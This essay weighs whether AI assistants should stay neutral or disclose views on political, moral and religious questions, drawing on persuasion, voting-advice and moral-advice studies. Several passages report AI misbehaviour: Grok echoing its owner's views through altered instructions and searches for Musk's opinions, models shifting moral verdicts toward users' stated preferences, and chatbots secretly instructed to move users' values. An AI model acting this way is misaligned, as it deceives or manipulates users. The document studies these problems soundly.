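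A company can make an AI assistant favor one side with a single instruction. Tsirtsis and colleagues ran the published instructions for X's "Explain this post" button on 78 posts about abortion. Grok's explanations supported pro-life posts more often than pro-choice ones. The researchers traced this difference to one guideline, which asked for "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives".

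### Testing the argument against the measured effects

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, point out that people must receive a message before they can accept it. People who make the scale argument often overlook the first step. On the platform that Velez and colleagues built, questions about abortion made up 0.04 per cent of conversations and questions about immigration 0.3 per cent. They also cite Anthropic's finding that about one American conversation with Claude in 10,000 asked for a voting recommendation, even in late September 2026, weeks before the midterm elections.

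The 1-point effect of covert argument is already an average over everyone in the group, including people who never saw the arguments. If 20 million voters used such an assistant before a referendum on basic income, 1 point would be 200,000 votes. But the researchers chose an issue on which opinions move easily, and a deliberate campaign should have more effect than an accidental lean. Their weekly surveys also showed no sign that the effect grew with time. On the other hand, their assistant pushed supporters and opponents in opposite directions, which would largely cancel out in a vote, whereas a shared lean pushes everyone the same way.

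Aldahoul and colleagues tested something closer to an accidental lean and found no effect. The uncertainty around their result still leaves room for a shift of about a point, the size that matters to the scale argument. So the evidence counts against large effects from ordinary leans but doesn't rule out small ones that could decide a close vote.

Those who favour disclosure can reply that a neutral assistant also affects opinion at scale. In the 2024 experiment by Fisher and colleagues, on subjects liberals usually support, the neutral chatbot moved both Democrats and Republicans so far in a liberal direction that the liberal chatbot had no further effect. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) reports that AI news summaries also reduce negative emotion. Many people would welcome that, but it would hurt a campaign that depends on public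 anger.

Balance may also make people less certain. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, conversations with an AI reduced people's confidence in their political views for up to 21 days, and the researchers found no evidence that an AI could increase it. If balanced answers work similarly, people in a country that relied on them would become less sure of their opinions, which favours compromise and perhaps also the current law. If an assistant stays silent, people rely on whichever other sources they find. No developer can avoid affecting opinions, but one that doesn't argue for its own conclusions can probably keep the effect smaller and less uniform.

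### What follows for the two kinds of assistant

An assistant that aims at neutrality but has an unnoticed lean will probably change few minds on issues people have argued about for years. The danger is greater when someone asks directly about a subject they hardly know, because the answer may supply most of what they believe about it and they have no warning to look further. Developers should therefore check answers to such questions for leans first, comparing both the number of claims and the number of words on each side.

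An assistant that states its view gives users a reason to be careful, but perhaps a weak one, because the warning that halved persuasion mentioned manipulation and "I think it should be legal" does not. How far a disclosed opinion moves people probably depends on how much argument comes with it. Two sentences of opinion followed by the best opposing case should move people far less than the conversation that moved them by 21 points, although these experiments cannot show how much less. An assistant that answers every objection with ten more claims would be much closer to that conversation, even if it had disclosed its view at the start. A developer worried about users' independent judgement could have the assistant state its view once, when asked, and argue for it further only if the user wants to hear more.

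## Political questions

A user who asks "Should immigration be reduced?" wants a judgement about a policy. A user who asks "Who should I vote for?" wants help with an action they must take by a fixed date, and one who asks "Write an op-ed for a wealth tax" has already taken a side. An assistant that aims at neutrality and one that discloses a perspective would answer the first two very differently but write much the same op-ed.

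### "Should immigration be reduced?"

The question of whether to cut immigration leaves out the country and the starting level. In Britain, net migration fell from a peak of more than 900,000 a year in 2023 to about 204,000 in the year to June 2025, so people who remember the old figure may be asking for a cut that has already happened. An assistant should start with current numbers, whether it stays neutral or discloses a view. It should also separate workers, students, relatives and refugees, because many people want fewer of one group and more of another.

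Part of the dispute over immigration is factual, and neutral and disclosing assistants should report that part identically. In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences reviewed the research and concluded that immigration had very little effect on the overall wages of native-born workers over ten years or more. The losses the reviewers found were mostly among earlier immigrants and people who had not finished high school. A neutral assistant would create a false balance if it replaced the main finding with "economists disagree", and a disclosing assistant that favoured immigration would mislead people if it left out the losses.

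The neutral assistant would then explain why people who accept these findings still disagree. Some think a government owes most to its poorest citizens, or that change should be slow enough for newcomers to settle in. Others give more weight to what migrants gain by moving. The disclosing assistant would cover the same ground and might add:

> I'd keep Britain's work visas at about their current level. I count the gains to migrants as a reason to let them come. Many people think a government should consider only its own citizens' interests, and if you agree with them, the case for admitting fewer low-paid workers is much stronger.

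This shows the user whose gains the assistant is counting, which a balanced answer can easily leave unclear. But the view applies to one country at one time. Someone with the same values might support more immigration to Japan and less to a country with a severe housing shortage, so "I'm in favour of immigration" would disclose very little.

### "Who should I vote for?"

A neutral assistant would ask which issues matter to the user and compare the parties' promises on them, without naming a party it favours. A disclosing assistant could name one, but a short answer could not explain that choice properly, because it depends on dozens of issues and on guesses about which promises the party will keep. By contrast, a reader who learns why an assistant supports assisted dying can reject the one value that decided its view.

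Either assistant could instead work out which party best fits the user's own opinions. Websites called voting advice applications, such as Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, already do this with questionnaires. One common method measures the distance between a voter and each party:

distance = sum over all issues of (importance × |voter's position − party's position|)

Here is an invented example, with positions from 1 to 11 and importance from 1 to 5:

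| Issue | Importance | Voter | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricting immigration | 5 | 9 | 10 | 6 |
| Higher taxes for more services | 3 | 8 | 3 | 8 |

Party A is 20 points away (5 × 1 + 3 × 5) and party B is 15 points away (5 × 3 + 3 × 0), so the method recommends B. If the voter rates the importance of services at 1 instead of 3, A's distance falls to 10 while B's stays at 15, and the method recommends A. A questionnaire asks voters for these ratings, but a chatbot may guess them from the conversation, and the user won't see the guess.

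*Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (Atkinson and Saproza, 2026) compared a chatbot with this method. The researchers gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash the views of 6,022 people who had voted in Germany's 2025 election, covering taxes, immigration and climate policy, and how much each person cared about these issues. Gemini recommended a party for each person, and the researchers checked its choices against experts' estimates of where the parties stood.

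For just over half of the voters, the party Gemini selected matched their opinions better than the one they had voted for. For about 12 per cent it was a worse match, and for the rest it was the same party. The improvement was 43 per cent larger among people with the least interest in politics than among those with the most. This is an argument against refusing to help, since conventional voting tools mainly attract people who already follow politics.

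But Gemini also favoured some parties over others. It recommended the far-right AfD to 29 per cent of the sample. The distance formula recommended the party to 19 per cent, and 15 per cent had voted for it. Gemini recommended the left-wing Die Linke to under 2 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for the formula. Most of the extra AfD recommendations went to people whom the formula matched with the centre-right CDU/CSU or the liberal FDP. Atkinson and Saproza suggest that the AfD may appear more often in the training text, or that Gemini places the parties differently from the experts. A better match on three issues is a narrow benefit, because voters may have rejected the AfD for reasons the survey data did not include. The paper does not make clear whether Gemini could see how each person had voted, which would have made some matches too easy.

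Before the general election of October 2025, the Dutch data protection authority warned that chatbots were unreliable voting aids. It had compared four chatbots with two established voting tools. The chatbots ranked either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first in more than 56 per cent of cases, and one chatbot did so in more than 80 per cent (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *AP warns*, 2025). The PVV came first in 30 per cent of cases and GroenLinks-PvdA in 25 per cent (Dutch News, *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns*, 2025). Polls at the time gave the two together just over a third of the vote (torre.news, *Dutch regulator issues AI election advice warning*).

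However, popularity is the wrong standard for a matching tool. The University of Amsterdam's *Don’t ask AI for election advice* (2025) gives better evidence of a fault. It reports that some parties hardly ever appeared, even when the voter's positions matched theirs perfectly. The chatbots also seldom suggested the centrist party D66, which went on to win the most votes. The authority did not think the bias was intentional. TRT World's *AI chatbots ‘unreliable and biased’ in election guidance, says Dutch watchdog* reports that the authority attributed the faults to the way chatbots work.

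The Dutch authority asked companies to stop people from using chatbots as voting guides, according to Al Jazeera's *Don’t ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025). Companies have had mixed success with such limits. OpenAI said in 2024 that it had told ChatGPT not to recommend candidates even when asked, but Atkinson and Saproza found that the models they tried usually gave a recommendation when pressed. In Princeton's audit before the 2026 midterms, outright endorsements were rare.

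Instead of refusing, the assistant might do better to look up the parties' current positions, ask the user to rate the importance of each issue, and show the calculation. The result would still depend on design choices, and *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) describes research on Smartvote, a Swiss voting tool, in which seemingly small ones substantially changed the recommendations. But users and outside critics could check the calculation, which they cannot do when a chatbot just names a party.

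### "Write an op-ed for a wealth tax"

Both assistants should write the op-ed, because it will express the user's opinion, not the assistant's. A neutral assistant has to be equally willing to write against the tax, and to do it equally well. The Swedish election study, *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026), found that models mostly took whichever side the request named. When a request called a proposal a good idea, the six models supported it in 83 to 93 per cent of their texts on average. When a request called it a bad idea, they opposed it in 97 to 99 per cent. These figures don't measure whether the models argued both sides equally well.

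An op-ed can leave out inconvenient facts, but it should not make false claims. Twelve members of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, had a tax on net wealth in 1990, and only four did in 2017. A writer who supports the tax may leave this out, but the assistant should not write that more and more countries are adopting it. After the draft, it could warn the user that opponents will mention the countries that dropped the tax.

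The disclosing assistant might add, also outside the article, that it usually opposes wealth taxes and that the user should check whether it has made the case for them too weakly. The note would be useful if that view did weaken the draft, since the user is relying on the assistant's effort. Putting the assistant's doubts into the article itself would spoil it.

### Elections, governments and owners

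Elections give an assistant special reasons for restraint. Voters cannot take back a vote the way they can revise an opinion about immigration. Rival candidates cannot answer what an assistant tells a voter in private. A slight bias in what an assistant tells all its users could also decide a close election.

Assistants also have reason not to announce which party they prefer, because the party in power would have an obvious motive to reward or punish their developers. When President Trump signed an order on AI purchases in July 2025, he said that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). Withholding a preference gives politicians less to complain about, but it can't fully protect a company, because officials can call a balanced answer ideological too.

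A few companies also supply most of the assistants people use, and their models often resemble one another. Bruinsma and colleagues found that models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google and Mistral took similar positions across 107 Swedish issues. A voter who consults a second assistant may therefore get much the same opinion.

The best reason for disclosure is that the owners of AI companies have political interests. Elon Musk spent more than $250 million helping Trump and other Republicans in the 2024 elections. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has helped fund Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes strict AI regulation, and Anthropic has given $20 million to a group that supports AI safeguards. A wealth tax would cost some owners a lot of money, and immigration rules affect which engineers their companies can hire.

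A company can disclose these interests without its assistant taking a side. If a user asks about a candidate the developer's executives have funded, the assistant could mention the donation and still decline to recommend anyone. Donations are also easier to report accurately than a model's political lean, because they are often on the public record. The experiments with coin jars and house prices suggest that many users would not know how much to discount the answer, but journalists and rival candidates could also use the information.

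### Grok and its owner's opinions

xAI's Grok shows how an owner's perspective can affect answers without users being told. In May 2025, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions on X. xAI said that someone had changed the model's instructions without authorisation, and it began to publish those instructions. Musk, who was born in South Africa, had himself often claimed that white farmers there were being persecuted.

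That July, Grok told a user that misinformation was the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Musk apologised for the answer and promised to fix it. The next day, a new version named low fertility rates, one of Musk's regular concerns. The *New York Times* later put 41 political questions to different versions of Grok and found that xAI's updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half of them. The answers to about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, so Musk could evidently change Grok's politics but not control the changes precisely.

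Grok 4, released the same month, sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before it answered. In *Grok* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison reports that when he asked the model for a one-word answer on whether it supported Israel or the Palestinians, it first searched X for Musk's posts on the conflict. In an answer to a similar question, 54 of 64 citations concerned Musk's views, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025). Other users' logs showed searches for his opinions on abortion and immigration. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* reports that the company has since stopped these searches.

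xAI may not have intended these searches. Its explanation was that Grok, when asked what it thought, reasoned that an AI has no opinions and looked for the views of its company or owner instead. The instructions that xAI published did not tell Grok to consult Musk, so anyone who relied on them would have missed the influence. Users discovered it because they could read the model's searches and working notes. A company that wants to disclose what shapes its assistant's answers therefore has to examine what the model does as well as what the company told it to do.

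### The American rules on "woke AI"

*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an order Trump signed on 23 July 2025, applies to language models that federal agencies buy. It does not regulate what companies offer the public, although a company that sells the same model to both might change it for everyone.

Agencies may buy only models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asks for those judgements or can readily find out about them.

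The order's definition of neutrality is one-sided. It treats systemic racism and unconscious bias as parts of a dogma, though many Americans regard both as real, and it gives no example of a right-wing dogma. The order also concentrates on what developers intend, so a political lean that a model picked up by accident from its training text would not break the rule against deliberately encoding judgements.

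The order accepts disclosure, within limits. It instructed the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets rules for federal agencies, to let vendors meet the requirement to be transparent about ideological judgements by disclosing a model's system prompt, specifications or test results. It also told OMB to avoid demanding sensitive technical data where practicable. But disclosure satisfies only that transparency requirement, and it does not excuse false statements. A vendor that openly sold a socialist model could meet the requirement, and an agency could still reject the model for manipulating answers in favour of a dogma.

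OMB's guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), followed on 11 December 2025. Agencies must ask every vendor for its acceptable use policy, a summary of the model's training, risks and test scores, guidance for users, and a way to report biased answers. They may also ask for system prompts and the results of bias tests, such as those using paired prompts. Agencies use this information to judge whether the model complies, but members of the public who use a government chatbot may never see it, so the guidance does little to make a perspective accessible to them. Hickok (2026) also criticises OMB for letting vendors evaluate themselves.

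The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's buying, then struggled to turn these principles into a contract. Its March 2026 draft required vendors to make "commercial efforts" to ensure that their models complied. The June draft simply required them to "ensure" compliance, as Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* explains. The final version dropped the ban on partisan or ideological judgements. Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026) reports that vendors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factually, and that the government may test for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend a model at any time.

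Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law, greeted the change with "Hallelujah" and called the earlier requirement unworkable. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worried that "ideological" could mean whatever an official wanted. Both comments appear in Will (2026), *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*. McSherry's worry applies even to balanced answers, because an official who thinks only one side of the immigration debate is reasonable might regard a fair account of the other side as ideological.

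As of early December 2026, the following rules are in force:

- **The executive order** still requires agencies to buy only models that follow both principles.
- **OMB's guidance** applies until 11 December 2027, unless OMB extends or changes it. It exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply it to them where practicable.
- **GSA's clause** took effect on 19 October 2026 as a departure from its usual regulations. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* notes that formal rulemaking is still to follow. Vendors must also provide documents about the "unbiased AI principles" on request.
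- **The Pentagon's memo** of 20 October 2026 calls compliance with the White House directives mandatory and gives buyers template contract language, as Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*.

### A different centre in every country

An assistant cannot simply aim for the political middle, because the middle differs between countries. Switzerland, Norway and Spain tax net wealth, so someone there who wants to abolish the tax is asking for a change. The United States has never had a federal wealth tax, and the best-known supporters of one are on the left of the Democratic Party. An answer that treated a wealth tax as an ordinary part of a tax system would sound unremarkable in Switzerland but partisan in the United States.

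Parties with similar names also take different positions. In Denmark, governments led by the centre-left Social Democrats have tightened asylum rules in ways that many Americans would associate with the Republicans. Germany has recognised a third legal gender since 2018. According to the party positions that Bruinsma and colleagues used, Sweden's Social Democrats and Moderates, who lead rival blocs, both completely oppose introducing one, while the Left Party, the Greens and the Centre Party completely support it. Five of the six models supported the idea on average, even though most looked moderate overall. Their support may partly reflect the wording of the requests, since models tended to back whatever proposal they were asked to write about.

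The same study found no statistically significant lean towards any Swedish party. A similar American test placed every model closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans. Bruinsma and colleagues suggest that the results differ partly because Sweden is generally to the left of the United States on matters such as taxes and welfare. The number of parties may matter too, because a model with moderate views can sit between several of Sweden's eight parties, while the American test offers only two.

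For questions about policy, an assistant should say which country's debate it is describing. It should not guess the country from the language alone, since a question in German could come from Germany, Austria or Switzerland. Where a government jails its opponents, people can safely publish only the opinions it permits, so an assistant that took the middle position in the published debate would help to enforce the restriction. A user in such a country who asks about immigration, or about the government itself, should still get the banned arguments and the same facts as everyone else.

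## Moral questions

The level of disagreement varies more across moral questions than across party politics. Almost everyone now accepts that slavery was wrong, while thoughtful people are divided about abortion and eating meat. Users also ask about personal decisions that have never been public controversies, such as whether to break a promise. Most moral questions lack the features that justify special restraint in an election, such as a fixed date and rival candidates who can't reply.

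### "Was slavery wrong?"

An assistant that gave this question a balanced answer might write:

> Critics of slavery argued that it violated human dignity. Defenders argued that it supported the economy and that owners looked after the people they enslaved. The answer depends on which values matter most to you.

The first three sentences are accurate, but the answer still fails. It implies that informed people remain divided, which is false, and that someone could reasonably rank cheap cotton above other people's freedom. It also omits that the case for slavery relied on false beliefs about enslaved people and ignored their interests. The newspapers that balanced lynchings against the victims' alleged crimes failed in the same way.

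A disclosing assistant could make a smaller mistake by writing "I think slavery was wrong", which invites readers to adjust for the assistant's personal leaning. Neutral and disclosing assistants alike should say that slavery was wrong and explain why. A policy of neutrality on contested value questions allows this, because whether slavery was wrong is not a contested question.

If a user asks how slaveholders defended slavery, either assistant should set out their arguments in full. Related questions can still be open, such as whether governments should now compensate the descendants of enslaved people, and a balanced answer suits that one. The list of settled questions has to stay short, or a developer could add whatever its staff feel sure about.

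### "Is it wrong to eat meat?"

A neutral assistant would begin with the facts, such as which animals feel pain and how farms keep them. It would then explain that some people object to all avoidable suffering, some object only to factory farming, and others think human interests matter so much more that eating meat is fine. A disclosing assistant would give the same facts and might add:

> I'm fairly sure it's wrong to buy meat from farms where animals suffer for most of their lives, if you can eat well without it. I'm much less sure that it's wrong to kill an animal that has lived well, because I don't know how much an animal loses by dying. If you think animals' suffering matters far less than people's enjoyment of food, you'll probably disagree with me about both.

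### A user's own dilemma

Suppose a user writes: "I promised my mother she could stay at home, but her dementia is getting worse and I can't cope. Would it be wrong to move her into a care home?" An assistant that only surveyed opinion would explain that some people put promises first and others put the carer's health first. The user already knows this, because they face that conflict themselves. Critics of neutrality can fairly say that such an answer abandons someone who needs help, since the user has to decide and leaving things as they are is also a decision.

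But a neutral assistant can do more than survey opinion. It can ask what the mother most wanted from staying at home, whether she is safe at night and whether the family could pay for help, and then work through the decision using the user's own values. That may be enough. If the user still asks whether the move would be wrong, a disclosing assistant can answer:

> From what you've told me, I don't think so. Your promise matters, but you made it before you knew what her care would involve, and she needs carers who can cope. I'd think again if she could live safely at home with help you can afford.

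The argument from scale is weaker here than on a public issue, because every family's circumstances differ, but a general tendency in a model could still push many families the same way. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, reports that language models favour inaction in moral dilemmas and answer "no" more often than "yes", even when the situation is logically the same. A model with a strong bias towards "no" might give that answer both to "Would it be wrong to move her?", which supports the move, and to "Should I move her?", which opposes it.

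### Taking someone's word on a moral question

A user who accepts the assistant's moral verdict without weighing the reasons is showing moral deference, basing a moral judgement purely on someone else's. *Moral Testimony* (Hills 2013) explains why many philosophers find this odd. It usually seems fine to ask a friend whether animals can suffer and believe the answer. But if you ask whether it is acceptable to eat them and simply believe that answer too, you seem to have skipped thinking you should have done yourself.

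Hills rejects two simple explanations of why people refuse to defer to others on moral questions. The first is that there is no moral knowledge to pass on. If that were so, people should stop making moral judgements altogether, but those who refuse to defer want to make up their own minds. The second is that nobody can tell who judges reliably, but that would give people just as much reason to doubt their own judgement.

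Hills's own explanation is that testimony can pass on moral knowledge but usually not moral understanding, which she describes as a set of abilities. Someone who understands why it is wrong to buy factory-farmed chicken can follow an explanation, give it in their own words, work out the conclusion from the reasons, and do the same for similar cases, such as eggs from caged hens. Someone who has only been told that buying the chicken is wrong may have no idea what to think about the eggs. She adds that a shopkeeper who gives the right change only because somebody said it was right does the right thing, but not for the reasons that make it right.

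Hills does not conclude that deference is always unacceptable. She discusses Karen Jones's example of Peter, who opposes sexism but is bad at recognising it, and should sometimes believe women who tell him that a man is sexist. A short reply to Hills, *testimony and moral understanding* (2013), goes further and argues that relying on testimony can be less than ideal without being bad.

*In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) denies that moral testimony poses any special problem. Sliwa imagines a couple who ask a friend whether it would be fair to have the wealthier parents pay more for their wedding. The couple would gain from a yes, so the friend is probably a better judge, and further thought might only help the couple talk themselves into that answer.

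Sliwa explains the disturbing cases differently. A man who phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin his new suit to save a drowning child is disturbing because he doesn't already know the answer, but given that he doesn't, he is right to ask. Relying on a friend's verdict about eating meat is troubling because the question is controversial. Another equally sensible friend might have given the opposite answer, so one friend's verdict is poor evidence, just as one expert's opinion can't settle whether a disputed painting is a Monet. Hills accepts that these factors explain part of the oddity but doubts that they explain all of it.

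### A bare verdict or a view with reasons

Hills's and Sliwa's arguments both count against an assistant that gives only a verdict on eating meat. Hills's account implies that the user gains no understanding, and Sliwa's implies that the verdict is weak evidence. A bare verdict does less harm on slavery, because someone who sincerely doesn't know whether slavery is wrong needs the right answer first.

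An assistant that explains its view at least gives the user something to understand. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that testimony can be a source of moral understanding when it is cooperative rather than mainly deferential. Jones and Schroeter (2014) add that people who deliberate well together may sometimes have to defer to one another, within limits. A user who asks an assistant for its reasons, objects to them, and tests them on another case is cooperating in a similar way.

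Many users may not weigh the reasons an assistant gives for its moral advice. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) reports a May 2023 experiment in which 1,269 people judged whether to push a stranger off a bridge to save five others from a runaway trolley. When ChatGPT's advice favoured pushing, 70 per cent approved of pushing if the advice came with an argument and 77 per cent if it didn't. When the advice was against pushing, 27 per cent approved with an argument and 23 per cent without one. Including an argument made no significant difference.

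Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, found much the same with everyday dilemmas. In one, someone promises to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200, then learns it would sell for $300 online. The researchers had 663 people in Britain give their opinion, talk to a chatbot and then read its advice to take the selfish option. Advice with sensible reasons was no more persuasive than a bare recommendation followed by a summary of the dilemma. Absurd reasons, such as that the laptop might become sentient and feel underappreciated, moved people away from the advice. The researchers conclude that people check whether advice seems good enough and, if it does, defer to it.

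The evidence is mixed. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), an AI's recommendations influenced moral judgements more when they came with reasons, and then had about as much influence as social pressure from people. Even if most users skim the reasons, giving them lets people reject advice when they are plainly bad, as Landes's experiment shows. To encourage understanding as well, an assistant could ask for the user's own view first, or offer a similar case to try.

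### Saying how sure the answer is

The sample answer about meat discloses moral uncertainty by giving degrees of confidence ("fairly sure", "much less sure") and by naming the principle that someone would have to reject to disagree. Saying only "This is a difficult question" does neither, and comes close to the deliberate vagueness that Anthropic forbids.

A single confidence figure can hide whether an assistant's doubt is factual or moral. Suppose an assistant is 90 per cent sure that caged hens suffer, and 70 per cent sure that it is wrong to cause such suffering for cheaper eggs. If these judgements are independent, it should be 0.9 × 0.7 = 63 per cent sure that buying the eggs is wrong for this reason. Most of the remaining doubt is moral, and even conclusive evidence that caged hens suffer would raise the figure only to 70 per cent. The assistant should therefore report its factual and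 moral doubts separately. It should also distinguish its confidence that an act is wrong from its recommendation. Someone who sees only a 30 per cent chance that eating meat is seriously wrong may still have good reason to stop, if they would give up little by stopping.

A number is useful only if it reflects something about the model. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, measured uncertainty by asking a model the same question 15 times and calculating

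uncertainty = −(1 / log *K*) × sum of (*p* × log *p*)

where *K* is the number of possible verdicts (five in their study) and *p* is the share of runs that gave each verdict. The result is 0 if every run agrees and 1 if the runs are spread evenly over all five. If 12 runs blame one person and 3 blame another, it is 0.31. Verdicts with higher scores were more likely to change when the researchers retold the story, so a developer could use the score to make an assistant sound less sure when its verdict is fragile. But the score measures stability, not truth, since a model can repeat a bad judgement 15 times.

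Naming the principle avoids false precision, but an assistant can name the wrong one. Many people would say that whether abortion is permissible depends on whether a foetus has a right to life. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1971 that abortion can be permissible even if the foetus has that right, because a right to life does not include a right to use another person's body. An assistant that opposes abortion would therefore also have to explain why it rejects Thomson's argument.

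### How people rate the advice, and what it does to them

In 2024, 900 people rated two sets of advice on 50 dilemmas, one from OpenAI's GPT-4o and one from Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". They found GPT-4o's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025, *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*). Nuance was the only quality on which the ratings did not differ significantly, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*.

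These ratings measure how good advice seems. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a reply to an earlier study of this kind, attributes the high ratings to style. Knowledge at Wharton reports that Appiah, asked about a similar result, credited the AI's persuasiveness and its ability to find a "cultural average". Advice that reflects the cultural average pleases most raters but can still be badly wrong, as it would have been about slavery in 1850.

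More recent experiments show that moral advice can have lasting effects. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, had 124 people discuss 20 dilemmas with one of two chatbots. One argued from moral rules and the other from overall well-being. People moved towards their own chatbot's principles. Two weeks later, the difference between the groups had fallen from 0.90 to 0.53 standard deviations on rule-based thinking, and from 0.98 to 0.73 on thinking about consequences. Participants judged the same dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered the arguments. In a second experiment, however, the shifts also affected opinions about public policy.

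In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) secretly told a chatbot to change how wrong 53 people in Hong Kong considered acts such as a manager promoting an underqualified relative. On a nine-point scale, lenient ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and severe ones fell from 7.5 to 7.1, and the changes lasted at least two weeks. Participants found this chatbot about as likeable and convincing as a neutral one. The chatbot usually pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, and extreme answers tend to drift that way anyway when people are asked again. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this drift as the explanation, but their sample was small.

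The researchers in both studies told the models what to argue. An ordinary assistant with an accidental lean would probably have less effect, as Aldahoul and colleagues found in politics.

### The same dilemma told differently

Sliwa's best reason for taking advice is that the adviser doesn't share the asker's bias. That reason fails if an assistant adopts the asker's opinion. *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs* (Tennant, Henke and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models do this in 48,000 simulated conversations about 200 dilemmas. When the user stated a preference, GPT-5.4 Pro and two Gemini models moved towards it by 2 to 6.5 per cent of the scale on average, and by up to 75 per cent in single cases. These models also adjusted their reasons, sometimes in language apparently meant to clear the user's conscience. Claude Opus 4.6 showed no significant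 shift.

All four models sometimes reversed their advice when only the presentation changed. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found similar instability when four older models judged who was at fault in 2,939 disputes from Reddit.

| What changed | Study | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the reasons for and against | Tennant and colleagues | 13–22% |
| Reasons given in one message or spread over two | Tennant and colleagues | 10–24% |
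| Trivial details | Van Nuenen and Sachdeva | 7.5% |
| Point of view of the story | Van Nuenen and Sachdeva | 24.3% |

The figure for trivial details is about what chance would produce, since the older models changed their answers on 4 to 13 per cent of disputes when asked again. The other changes matter more to users. In Tennant's conversations, a reason had more influence when it came last in a separate message. A carer who ends by describing exhaustion might therefore get different advice from one who ends with the promise.

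An assistant's moral judgments can also be too steady. In dilemmas that an AI agent might face, Claude barely changed its answers when the user gave it a relevant new reason to act. A good adviser changes its advice when the facts change, but not when the same facts are presented in a different order.

### Whose morality?

An assistant that states moral views could spread one culture's values worldwide. In *Amazing, They All Lean Left* (2025), Neuman, Coleman and colleagues asked seven models to rank care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. All seven ranked care first and fairness second, which the researchers attribute partly to training text from Western, urban and college-educated sources. The rankings are self-reports and may not match the advice the models give. If they do match, an assistant might tell the exhausted carer not to feel guilty about what the rest of the family sees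 as a serious breach of duty to a parent.

A balanced answer does not fully avoid this objection, because somebody's values determine which considerations it includes. An assistant cannot avoid it by applying each user's own principles either. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) warns that this could make the assistant an echo chamber, and asks what should happen if those principles are inadmissible. It also warns that people who let AI make their moral decisions could lose the ability to make such decisions themselves.

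The objection goes too far if it rules out every moral judgement across cultures. Many societies have accepted slavery, and an assistant should still tell anyone who asks that it was wrong. The objection is stronger on questions like the carer's, where people from different traditions can defend different answers. In those cases, the assistant could ask what the family expects instead of guessing from the user's name or country, and state what it is weighing: "I'm putting your health ahead of the promise, and some families would do the opposite." A user who thinks the promise should come first then knows which part of the advice to reject.

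## Religious questions

People ask AI assistants what a religion teaches ("What do Muslims believe about Jesus?"), how to follow it ("May I eat this during Lent?") and whether it is true ("Did the resurrection happen?"). An assistant that stays neutral and one that discloses its perspective need to answer differently only when the user asks whether a religion is true.

ChatGPT gets about 70 million enquiries about religion a week, 45 per cent of them about Islam and 34 per cent about Christianity, according to OpenAI figures in Christian Today's *Half of Christian questions on ChatGPT are attempts to understand the Bible*. About 22 million concern religious texts and 16 million the meaning of practices and holidays. So in more than half of these enquiries, the user wants an explanation, which an assistant can give without deciding whether the religion is true.

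### Answering about a religion and within one

Muslims regard Jesus as a prophet and the Messiah, born to the Virgin Mary, but not as the son of God. Most believe that the Romans did not crucify him and that God raised him to heaven. An assistant can report these beliefs whatever its own view of Jesus, and stating that view would add nothing. But it can still err by presenting one branch's beliefs as those of the whole religion. Ahmadis believe that Jesus survived the cross and died much later in Kashmir, but many other Muslims do not accept Ahmadis as Muslims, so even including the Ahmadi view touches on a dispute about who counts as a Muslim.

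Whether someone may eat cheese pizza on a Friday in Lent depends on their church. Catholics may, because their rule for that day forbids only meat, but Orthodox Christians who keep the full fast may not, because it also excludes dairy. The assistant should ask which church the user belongs to, or give both rules. It can explain the rules without adding a disclaimer that nobody has proved that fasting pleases God.

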